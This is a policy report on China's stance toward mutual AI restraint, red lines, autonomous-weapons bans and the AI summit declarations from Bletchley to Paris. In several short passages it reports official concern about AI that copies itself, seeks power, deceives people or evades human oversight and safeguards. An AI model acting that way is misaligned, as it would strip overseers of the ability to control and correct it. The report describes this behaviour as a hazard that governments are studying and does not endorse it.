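# China's Positions on Mutual AI Restraint and Red Lines in International Forums

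## What joint restraint would mean, and who speaks for China

China and the United States are the two main developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Since 2018, the Chinese government has signed, declined or proposed international texts on limits on AI, in settings ranging from United Nations talks on autonomous weapons to the 2026 meetings between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. Would China slow its development of frontier AI if other countries slowed theirs and each could verify the others' compliance? The question became practical in September 2026, when the head of the American AI company Anthropic publicly called for a slower pace.

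A slowdown is a deliberate reduction in the pace at which developers make more capable AI, and a pause is a temporary halt. One side can do either alone. Mutual restraint means that each side keeps to limits on condition that the other does too. It requires reciprocity, meaning that both sides accept comparable limits, and verification, meaning that each side can check that the other is keeping the agreement. What counts as comparable is debatable, since the same percentage cut in computing power would hurt a country with few advanced chips differently from a country with many.

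Some specialists doubt that such a bargain is near. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide to Chinese AI policy written after the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026, Matt Sheehan expected the important steps to be domestic, perhaps with some light coordination. He thought it unlikely that either government would act on the basis of "We do X because you've promised to do it too." His forecast concerns both governments and leaves open how Beijing would respond to a serious offer from Washington.

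### Four kinds of agreement

Much of the evidence people cite for Chinese restraint is about something other than slowing AI development. Some of it shows only that the government agrees a risk exists. In November 2023, China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration, whose signatories accepted that many AI risks are international and need international cooperation, but did not have to delay any training runs. The declaration appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements compiled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns against building superintelligence.

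Governments can also agree to ban a particular use of AI. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that AI should not have control of nuclear weapons. The agreement covers only military command, so a company in Beijing or San Francisco could train a model ten times larger than its last one without violating it.

Banning a capability goes further, because it rules out certain systems whatever their owners intend. In 2025 more than 200 people, including prominent AI researchers and former heads of state, signed a Call for AI Red Lines that urged the United Nations to set binding thresholds for AI development, as Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group recalled in DigiChina's specialist forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. A red line is a capability, behaviour or use of AI that the parties rule out. The term covers both the nuclear promise and, for example, a ban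 on systems that can copy themselves, so a report that China "supports red lines" does not show which of the two it supports. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces Chinese regulators' concern about self-copying systems to a safety framework of September 2024, whose drafters could not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources, replicate itself and seek power. They named this as a hazard to prepare for but did not forbid building such systems.

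Agreeing to slow development is a different kind of restraint because it limits the work itself. Yi Zeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, called for a pause in giant AI experiments by signing an open letter in March 2023, but he signed on his own behalf.

A state can consistently acknowledge the danger, keep AI away from nuclear launch, and still refuse to slow down. It may believe that good monitoring will contain the danger at full speed, or it may fear a rival's lead more than an accident. Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, a speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, leaned towards monitoring. He asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control", and he wanted the "fine steed of AI" to gallop "with both speed and stability". He did not ask for a slower pace.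 The American record looks similar. Washington signed at Bletchley and joined the nuclear statement, but according to a Straits Times headline, Trump dismissed warnings about AI in September 2026 to guard the US lead over China.

A ban on a capability can also slow development. Some abilities, such as hacking, tend to emerge as models improve overall, so developers who respect a ban on them must at some point stop making their models generally better. A lower threshold forces them to stop sooner, which gives a government that dislikes slowdowns reason to keep the threshold high or vague.

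### Five questions for any text

A reader can put the same five questions to every declaration, statement or proposal in this field.

1. Is it binding? A treaty creates legal obligations, and a declaration or a speech ordinarily does not. A readout, meaning a government's own published account of a meeting, carries less weight still as evidence of a deal, because the other side need not have agreed to it.

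2. Does it name a threshold? "Human control" is the usual phrase in Chinese and joint texts for keeping decisions, or AI itself, under human authority, and its scope changes from text to text. In DigiChina's forum Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies pointed out that "control" in Chinese AI policy may refer to political control, to cybersecurity or to a preference for domestic technology. A government could claim to have kept such a promise under any of these readings. A stated quantity of computing power, or a test that no model may pass, would leave it less room.

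3. Does it bind both sides equally? Limits with neutral wording can fall unevenly. The US government's voluntary testing scheme of June 2026 covers closed models only, as Domino Theory, a news and analysis site, observed, so the open models that Chinese companies give away escape it.

4. Can the other side check it? Checking a slowdown would mean learning, among other things, who is using large numbers of advanced chips and for what. Some of that information is obtainable in principle. Since November 2026 Washington has required overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users. But this is one government policing its own exports, and neither country has opened its domestic laboratories to the other by complying with it.

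5. Would keeping it cost China anything? A promise to abstain from what Beijing never meant to do says little about its willingness to give up something it wants.

The most important test of a promise to slow down is what it requires a party to give up. This test is also the easiest to apply too harshly, because promises that require little sometimes lead to more. The expanded version of the 2024 safety framework, released in 2025, did not require anyone to slow down, but Sheehan reports that its list of risks, including loss of human control, now serves as the plan for batches of new technical standards.

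### Who speaks for China

Chinese statements about AI can come from the head of state, a ministry, a newspaper or a professor, and foreign accounts often quote them side by side. MIRI's memo lists Xi's speech alongside Yi Zeng's remark that a superintelligence would see humans the way humans see ants. The speakers differ in whether they can commit the state and in how close they are to the people who can.

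Xi, who leads both the Communist Party and the state, outranks everyone else. According to Arcesati, the July speech contained Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, which is when an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. He had raised the danger at a Politburo study session in January, but about future technologies in general. Arcesati was not convinced that China's leaders worry about the same failures as the international AI safety community. Lu saw a "subtle but meaningful posture shift" and connected it to Chinese models' progress towards the frontier. She left open whether the shift was strategic or opportunistic.

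Other leaders have occasionally been blunter. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who sits on the Politburo Standing Committee and chairs the Party's science and technology commission, warned that "reckless competition among countries" over AI would end in a "gray rhino", a large and obvious threat that everyone ignores. His remedy was rules under the United Nations, but in the passage that MIRI quotes he did not propose limiting the pace of AI development.

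The ministries and agencies sit below the leadership and answer to Party commissions. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has the most direct control over Chinese laboratories and has written and enforced most of the country's binding AI rules. It runs compulsory registration and testing of models before release. Sheehan writes that for most of the past five years those tests looked for politically unwelcome content, and that the agency turned to cyberattacks, agents and loss of control only in the last two or so. Guidelines it issued jointly with other bodies in May 2026 require developers of AI agents to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. The agency also serves as the office of a Party commission under Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff. If China ever set a capability threshold for its own companies, this agency would probably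 write it, but it has little experience of discussing such matters with foreign officials.

The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, coordinates AI policy across ministries. The leadership gave it this role after ChatGPT appeared but never announced the decision. The agency also leads the national programme to spread AI through the economy, so any proposal to slow down would have to get past officials responsible for promoting adoption.

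Most of what foreigners hear from China about AI comes from the Foreign Ministry. Its arms control department handles AI, and the department's head has the title of coordinator for AI affairs. China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council in 2023 that mankind must have "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". Such a statement is official policy, and other governments can fairly hold China to it. But the ministry has no power of its own to require laboratories to build AI systems that can be stopped.

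The Ministry of Science and Technology influences policy more quietly. It has housed the office of Ding's commission since a reorganisation in 2023, and it advises the leadership on where AI is heading but has only an indirect role in regulation. It sent a vice-minister, Wu Zhaohui, to the Bletchley summit. According to Domino Theory, its minister, Yin Hejun, met the White House science adviser at a G20 gathering in North Carolina shortly before US–China talks planned for September 2026, and both countries signed principles there that discourage AI-specific laws except for problems that existing law does not cover. In August, the Foreign Ministry's senior AI official, Sun Xiaobo, had told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. The two positions may be compatible, but either one alone would give a lopsided idea of Chinese policy.

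An essay in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, does not commit any ministry to a position, but it shows what language the Party finds acceptable. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (roughly, "How to meet the real challenges of global AI governance"), 青原 (2026) wrote in November that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. 青原's recommendations were more cautious than this diagnosis. They included safety red lines that nobody may cross, room for industry to experiment, and international cooperation that begins with less sensitive topics such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Sheehan called the essay the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet, and adds that some may take it as the journal's own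 view and that it does not call for a slowdown.

Another reason to treat the *Qiushi* essay with care is that it repeats, almost word for word, Xi's July formula on human control and his objection to "overstretching" national security. Officials and Party writers routinely repeat his wording, so a long list of Chinese statements may reflect very few separate decisions.

The *Global Times*, a combative Party-owned newspaper, ranks well below *Qiushi*. It dismissed Anthropic's call for a slowdown as a "Cold War" tactic, which is some evidence of the mood in Beijing but weaker evidence of what Chinese negotiators would accept.

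The scientists who advise the Chinese state speak most openly about AI risk but are the least able to commit the government to anything. Xue Lan, a prominent policy scholar and government adviser, told Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese affairs, that loss of control was the most concerning of three kinds of AI risk. Yi Zeng has told the UN Security Council that AI carries a risk of human extinction. Both help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, as does the computer scientist Andrew Yao. China created the association after foreign contacts said it would need a safety institute to have a chance of joining an international network of them. Sheehan describes it as a group of existing organisations, formally outside the government but reportedly under the planning agency. He finds it unclear whether it has any power that its members did not already have. He also notes that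 the people best placed to talk to Americans often lack real power, while those with power often lack the experience or the wish to talk. Foreign visitors therefore probably overestimate how worried the Chinese government is.

### The capability gap and the export controls

Estimates from late 2026 agree that Chinese models trail American ones but differ on how far. In October, the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) described a lag that could reach nine months. The figures measure different things, and a gap of a few points on a test can take months to close. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the gap "narrow and fragile" (Chan and Castillo, *As the world debates the risks of AI, China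 closes the technology gap*, 2026). Part of the lag comes from export controls, which have restricted US sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since 2022. Washington still bans sales of its most advanced chips. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, a powerful but older processor. On 16 November the bureau tightened the rules on remote use of chips in third countries (Associated Press, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). Its stated aim is to hinder companies from countries of concern in training advanced models (quoted in Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). A day later, Nvidia's interim chief executive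 said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. Beijing had also been restricting H200 imports, and about 600,000 of the chips sat in Hong Kong awaiting shipment, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

If both countries stopped AI development today, the United States would keep its lead, so an equal halt is a worse deal for China than it sounds. The United States would give up the chance to widen that lead and would have to trust that China, only months behind, was not secretly catching up. American export controls already slow China without slowing American laboratories, and 青原 cites successive rounds of them as one reason trust between the major powers keeps falling.

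China would also gain something from slower American progress. In September its state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced US models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure. Beijing also held back H200 chips that its own companies wanted, to reduce its dependence on American technology, which suggests that it does not put speed above everything else.

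## Autonomous weapons: China's first red line for AI, 2018 to 2026

China first publicly supported an international ban on a kind of AI system in Geneva in April 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT appeared and the United States restricted sales of advanced chips. Governments meet there to discuss lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty whose members can add protocols on particular arms. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, uses the usual description of these weapons as ones that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. A group of governmental experts has led the talks since 2017. The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a new protocol.

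### A ban on use

On 13 April 2018 the Chinese delegation announced its "desire to negotiate and conclude" a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. Stop Killer Robots (2018), the main coalition campaigning on the subject, counted China among 26 states that supported a ban, but recorded the delegation's caveat that the ban was "limited to use only". Elsa Kania's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that on the same day the Chinese air force released details of a contest to evaluate fully autonomous drone swarms.

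The two announcements are compatible because a ban on use alone still allows a state to design, build, test and stockpile the weapon, which it can field quickly if the ban breaks down. Such a ban would have a precedent in the CCW, whose 1995 protocol on blinding lasers prohibits the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently, but not their development. China's choice to leave out development still matters a good deal to the question of whether it would slow AI development.

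It is also unclear how firmly Beijing held the position. In a written position paper submitted only days earlier, China had not backed a new agreement, Kania notes in the Lawfare version of the article. China had asked only for "full consideration of the applicability of general legal norms".

### Five characteristics and two test cases

The 2018 paper described a lethal autonomous weapon by five characteristics, which *China's position on autonomous weapons* quotes in full: lethality, autonomy, impossibility of termination, indiscriminate effects and evolution. China returned to them in 2022. At the CCW's review conference in December 2021, it submitted a broader position paper on regulating military uses of AI, which urged states to be prudent and not to seek absolute military advantage. The Next Web's *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021) dismissed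 that paper as "gibberish". The complaint in its title is fair, because general appeals to prudence do not stop anyone from building a particular weapon.

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) proposed that states prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. It listed the five characteristics as the basic features of an unacceptable system and suggested a legal instrument, modeled on the blinding laser protocol, against weapons "with all of the five characteristics". Acceptable systems could be highly autonomous as long as they stayed under human control, complied with the laws of war and let people suspend them at any time.

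Two examples show where the red line falls: a loitering munition (an explosive drone that circles an area until it finds a target) whose operator can call it back, and a swarm of armed drones that picks its own targets but has an off switch.

| Characteristic in the 2022 paper | Loitering munition with recall | Swarm with an off switch |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality: sufficient lethal payload and means | Yes | Yes |
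| Autonomy: no human intervention or control during the entire task | Doubtful, since the operator can call it back | Arguable: nobody chooses the targets, but somebody holds the switch |
| Impossibility of termination: no way to end the operation once it has started | No | No |
| Indiscriminate killing: attacks regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No, if it seeks one type of target | No, if its software can tell targets apart |
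| Evolution: learns from its environment and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | No, if its software is fixed | Only if it learns in the field |

Neither weapon meets the third condition, so neither falls under the ban. Few proposals would prohibit the munition, but the swarm is a harder case because its machines decide whom to attack, which is what most people fear about autonomous weapons.

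Even without an off switch, the swarm would not be banned if it still distinguished soldiers from civilians and did not learn in the field, because it would lack two of the five characteristics. It would not be acceptable either, since nobody could suspend it. China's paper has no rule for weapons that are neither banned nor acceptable. The list of characteristics is "not limited to" these five, so negotiators could add others, but if a weapon had to have every characteristic to be banned, each addition would narrow the ban.

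China asked that people be able to suspend a weapon "at any time" but offered no test of how reliable or how fast the control must be. An enemy may jam the radio link, or a swarm may finish its attack before an officer can react. A rival would also struggle to check such control, because an off switch may be a few lines of software, which inspectors cannot see from outside and which the owner can change after they leave. For acceptable systems, China proposed that governments exchange case studies, hold workshops and each choose their own measures, but it did not propose inspections anywhere in the paper.

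The definition therefore leaves armies free to use almost any autonomous weapon that a person can switch off, and some that nobody can switch off. China justified this definition by arguing that general prohibitions could undermine countries' legitimate defence and even their right to use the technology peacefully.

In 2022 seven European countries proposed to outlaw lethal weapons operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, according to *CCW Report*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. Their ban would cover more weapons than China's because it does not require a weapon to be indiscriminate or to learn, but it might well allow a swarm if an officer controlled its switch. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants a much broader ban,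 on autonomous weapons that target people, whether by design or in practice. That rule would make a swarm that targeted soldiers illegal even if an officer controlled its switch.

The 2022 paper addresses development in one line, where China wrote that countries "need to enhance self-restraint on research and development activities". This goes beyond its 2018 position, but each country would judge its own restraint, and China did not make its own conditional on anyone else's. It is not an offer of the kind of mutual restraint that matters for a slowdown.

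### Abstentions in New York

The UN General Assembly has voted on non-binding resolutions about autonomous weapons every year since 2023. China abstained in each of the first three years. The first resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and report on them. It passed the Assembly's disarmament committee by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to the United Nations, and *Large majority against killer robots* (2023) lists the United States among those in favour. In 2024 the Assembly adopted a second resolution by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to the United Nations. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots* (2024) lists China among the abstainers and says that many of the states that voted against the resolution or abstained were investing heavily in military AI.

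By December 2025 the American position had changed. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records a vote of 164 to 6 with 7 abstentions, in which the United States joined Russia, Israel and North Korea in voting no. China abstained again, which left it closer to the majority than the United States was. In 2026 the disarmament committee passed a further resolution with 163 votes in favour, the figure in the title of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, but that total does not show how China voted.

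The 2025 abstention is hard to reconcile with China's own papers. The resolution only called on the CCW's members to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", which is less than the protocol China had said in 2018 it wanted to negotiate. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) called the text "a modest approach" and pointed out that the resolution noted the Secretary-General's appeals for a treaty combining prohibitions and regulations, as China had itself proposed in 2022. Two possible explanations, both guesses, are that China wanted to keep the subject in Geneva, where it has a veto, or that it feared the Assembly would encourage a wider definition than its own.

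On the same day, the Assembly also voted 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, to hold informal exchanges in Geneva on military AI in general. The United States voted against the proposal. China neither voted against it nor abstained, so it either voted in favour or did not take part.

### The military AI summits

Outside the UN, the Netherlands started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). According to Just Security, the Dutch wanted to discuss more than autonomous weapons and to give the subject new momentum. They invited every state except Russia. The summits produced non-binding texts, some of which China accepted and others it refused.

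At The Hague in February 2023, China and the United States both endorsed a "call to action" on the responsible military use of AI. In Seoul in September 2024, the United States endorsed a longer "blueprint for action", but China did not. China's Foreign Ministry said afterwards that its delegation had set out Chinese principles at the summit and that China would remain open and constructive, a statement that does not explain the refusal. At A Coruña in 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither China nor the United States was among them. BTW Media, which reported the count, blamed strategic rivalry between the powers.

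The A Coruña principles emphasised human control over AI systems, clear military command and thorough risk assessment. China had asked for human control and risk mitigation in its own paper four years earlier, so the content alone is unlikely to explain why it did not endorse them. It may have objected partly because the process was Dutch and not a UN one, since Chinese leaders regularly say that rules for AI belong under the United Nations. But China had accepted the same process at The Hague. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, a commentary from a Canadian think tank, describes both great powers as abandoning initiatives meant to prevent the worst outcomes of AI warfare. That description fits the summits better than the Geneva talks, where China has kept taking part. In China (2025), a working paper for the CCW's annual meeting, Beijing called its own approach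 to military AI "responsible and constructive".

### What a narrow ban is worth

Critics say the Chinese definition would not make China give up any weapon it wants, so China gets credit for supporting a ban while its air force continues its work on swarms. No army wants a weapon that it cannot stop, that kills indiscriminately and that develops in ways its designers did not expect. Indiscriminate attacks are already illegal under the laws of war, so the ban would mostly repeat an existing prohibition. Kania thought the 2018 definition was very narrow, with many exclusions, while *China's position on autonomous weapons* calls the definition "somewhat narrow".

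A defender of the definition can argue that its narrowness makes a ban easier to agree on. China made a version of this argument in 2022, when it warned that as discussions broaden, "more concerns and divergencies will appear" and any outcome becomes harder to reach. This is a serious argument in a forum where every member has a veto, and the blinding laser protocol supports it, since that ban succeeded partly by covering only lasers designed to blind. A ban that restricts few armies today may also restrict more of them later. Few armies now have weapons that learn in the field beyond their designers' expectations, but some may come to want them, and a treaty signed beforehand would then constrain those armies.

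The CCW's review conference in November 2026 suggested that narrowing a proposed ban may not be enough to secure a treaty. Members had agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons that September (AFP, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026), but the conference did not start treaty negotiations. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including Russia and the United States. Russia argued that existing law already covered these weapons, while the United States preferred voluntary norms. Both countries were objecting to new binding rules in general, which a shorter list of banned weapons would not resolve.

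China did not obstruct the talks this time. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, China and Iran joined European and NATO states in expressing "support or willingness" for a new protocol. That phrase is loose, since the same account lists Britain, France and Germany among the countries that resisted being bound by a new law. China also risked little by expressing willingness, because Russia was certain to object. Still, Beijing was more open to a binding treaty on these weapons than Washington, even though Trump and Xi had discussed human control over them that same week.

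The conference gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and its members will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. If Russia and the United States dropped their objections, China would have to choose between a ban limited to weapons with its own five characteristics and a wider one that would cover weapons its armed forces want.

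## The AI summit declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi, 2023 to 2026

Between November 2023 and February 2026, governments held four AI summits, at Bletchley Park in England and then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. China attended all four and endorsed the declarations from Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, but none of the texts that governments adopted in Seoul. The summits left weapons to other forums. A note to the Paris statement, which Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reproduces, restricts it to civil uses of AI "in line with the approach of previous Summits". A government that signed any of the first three declarations could therefore let its military laboratories train any AI system without violating that declaration.

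### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, called the first summit and invited China over the objections of his predecessor, Liz Truss. He argued that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage every leading AI power, according to Henshall (2023) in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*. On 1 November, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

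The signatories accepted that the most capable models have "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They said this harm could come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which means AI systems doing something other than what people wanted. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. China agreed to this language more than two and a half years before the speech in which Xi, as far as outside specialists know, first spoke specifically of losing control of AI.

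They said these risks arise at the "frontier", meaning highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", as well as some narrower systems that could cause harm. Because "today" meant November 2023, the leading Chinese and American models of 2026 all qualify.

The signatories made modest commitments to address the danger. They resolved to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks. They would build a shared scientific understanding of those risks, and each government would write its own risk-based policies, which might differ "based on national circumstances". They assigned developers "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be open about how they planned to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. The Washington think tank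 CSIS, in *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024), later described the declaration as calling on developers to submit frontier models for safety testing. The declaration's wording is weaker than that, because a company that tested its own models and submitted them to nobody could still claim to have met it.

The declaration's signatories noted the "rapid and uncertain rate of change of AI" and the acceleration of investment, and concluded that it was therefore especially urgent to understand the risks and how to address them. They also agreed that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, a phrase that any government could later cite to oppose a slowdown.

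Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening session alongside the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. "We should ensure that AI always remains under human control," Wu said, according to RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023). He also asked for a testing and assessment system based on risk levels. Xi used almost the same formula on human control in July 2026.

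In the rest of the speech, Wu said that countries of any size have "equal rights to develop and use AI" and called for sharing AI with the public on open-source terms, according to Coulter, Sandle and James's report for Reuters. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023) adds that the delegation wanted equal weight for development and security and more say for developing countries. It also reports that the delegation promoted the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had launched two weeks earlier.

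Bill Drexel of the think tank CNAS told Henshall that the line about equal rights alluded to American export controls, which Washington had tightened on 17 October. If he was right, Wu was already stating a condition for any slowdown. A country that insists on an equal right to develop AI can accept limits that apply to everyone, but it will resist limits that preserve the current ranking of countries. The call for open source is a more practical obstacle, because nobody can recall a powerful model once people around the world have copied it. Open release therefore makes later limits harder to enforce, both on the government that wants it and on others.

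On 2 November a smaller group discussed safety testing. *Safety Testing* (2023), the British chair's summary, lists ten countries, the European Union and several Western AI companies as participants. The governments recognised that they had a growing role in ensuring that outsiders test frontier models before and after release. If they could do so securely, they also planned to share the results with other countries where a company would deploy the model. The summary does not list China. China's science ministry said on 3 November that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting the day before, and The Japan Times (2023) reported that Britain had not listed China among the "like-minded" participants and declined to explain why.

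At Bletchley, the closest step to verification was an agreement between governments to share test results, and China is not listed among those who agreed to it. China's absence is easy to miss in later accounts. In the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), British ministers credited "an unprecedented range of attendees" with a joint agreement on testing before and after release, so a reader could reasonably assume that China was among them.

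### Seoul, May 2024

The Seoul summit produced three government texts, which *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) lists together. Leaders agreed to a declaration and an annex on 21 May, and ministers agreed to a longer statement the next day. China signed none of them, though it had the opportunity to sign only one.

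Ten countries and the European Union took part in the Seoul summit's online leaders' session. CSIS reports that the hosts invited China only to the ministers' meeting, as at Bletchley. The lack of a Chinese signature on the leaders' texts therefore reflects whom Britain and South Korea invited and is little evidence of Beijing's views. In the annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the leaders based their cooperation on "openness, transparency, and reciprocity". These states, mostly American allies, were agreeing among themselves to reciprocity in the science of AI safety, not to comparable limits on development.

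China did attend on the second day. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024) lists China among the governments at the ministers' sessions and the Chinese technology company Tencent among the firms. Brian Tse, head of the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI, also spoke there. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union adopted the ministerial statement, but Landi's *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI* (2024) reports that China, "which was involved in the summit talks, did not sign".

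That statement, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), is more specific about danger than the Bletchley Declaration. Ministers described two ways a model could pose severe risks. It might help non-state groups develop or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight by getting around safeguards, deceiving people or undertaking unapproved "autonomous replication and adaptation". They planned to work with companies and scientists to identify thresholds at which such risks would be severe unless reduced, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris.

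The ministers' statement comes closer to a red line on capabilities than any other government text from the four summits, but China did not sign it. Signing would not have required a government to limit anything, because the ministers promised to look for thresholds but did not say what would happen when a model crossed one.

Neither Landi nor MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) gives Beijing's reason for not signing at Seoul. India, Saudi Arabia, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates all signed, so distaste for a Western club does not fully explain China's absence. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, only Brazil, China and Ireland are missing from the Seoul list. China does not seem to have objected to the content itself, since its safety framework of September 2024, issued four months later, named self-replication as a hazard. One guess is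 that China objected to following up on leaders' texts that other countries had written without it. Another is that it disliked the prominence the ministers gave to AI safety institutes, which several signatories had and China did not.

### The companies' promise to stop

Sixteen companies made safety commitments of their own on the first day of the Seoul summit. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and other American firms alongside companies from Canada, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. It also lists Zhipu.ai, a Chinese developer of large language models and the only Chinese company to join at the summit.

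Under the commitments, a company assesses the risks of its frontier models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It sets thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable and checks how close each model is to them. It explains how it will keep risks below those thresholds, for example by changing a model's behaviour or guarding its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. If the safeguards are not enough, the company undertakes, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

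If Zhipu set a threshold for how much a model could help with biological weapons and found halfway through training that a model exceeded it, the commitments would require Zhipu to add safeguards and test again, then abandon the model if it still exceeded the threshold. No other wording from the four summits would require anyone to stop building a model. The UK government emphasized this clause in its announcement and noted that companies from China and the United Arab Emirates had accepted it.

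The clause also differs from mutual restraint because each company promised to stop based on what its own model could do, regardless of what its competitors did. On paper, Zhipu therefore accepted a limit without asking for reciprocity. But the promise is voluntary, and each company chooses its own thresholds, with advice from others. Companies may also withhold information from the public for security or commercial reasons, and should then share it with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments". Zhipu could therefore tell Beijing things it never told Washington, leaving American officials less able to check whether it had stopped.

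The companies' definition of frontier AI leaves another gap. The Bletchley signatories compared models with "today's" best, but the companies dropped that word and committed only to cover models that match or exceed "the most advanced models". Read literally, this exempts any developer a few months behind the leaders, as Chinese developers generally are. That reading would be strange, but a company under commercial pressure might adopt it.

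The commitments could matter more if governments agreed on limits, because the companies' thresholds should "align with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party". If Beijing accepted a threshold in a treaty, Zhipu's rules should then include it. Until such a treaty exists, Zhipu's signature does not commit the Chinese government to anything.

Other Chinese companies have since adopted some of the same practices. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, compared the Seoul text with a set of AI Safety Commitments drawn up by Chinese industry and found distinctive similarities. Both include attacking models to test for severe threats, openness about what models can and cannot do, and internal structures for security. Carnegie hoped that more Chinese firms would join the Seoul commitments at the Paris summit. The UK government added organisations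 to the list a few days before that summit, according to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

### Paris, February 2025

French officials told CSIS in 2024 that they would widen the agenda, with safety as one of five topics, and they renamed the event the AI Action Summit. The website of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 60 signatories to the summit's statement on "Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet": 58 countries, including China, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission.

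The signatories named six priorities: wider access to AI; open, safe and trustworthy AI; innovation without concentrated markets; good effects on work; environmental sustainability; and better coordination of international governance. Founding members launched a platform to support AI in the public interest. All the signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and saw a need for a network of observatories to track AI's effects on jobs.

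The statement covers safety in one paragraph of three sentences. The signatories agreed that the benefits of AI depend on "Trust and Safety", praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity" and to continue work on transparency. Information integrity is the only specific risk the statement mentions. It does not use the words "catastrophic" or "frontier", and it does not mention losing control of AI or the thresholds that ministers in Seoul had hoped to discuss by then.

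China sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing to the 2025 Paris summit, a more senior official than the vice-minister it had sent to Bletchley, although the Paris declaration contained much less about extreme risk. Zhang said that China was willing to work with others to safeguard security and share its achievements in AI, according to RTHK (2025).

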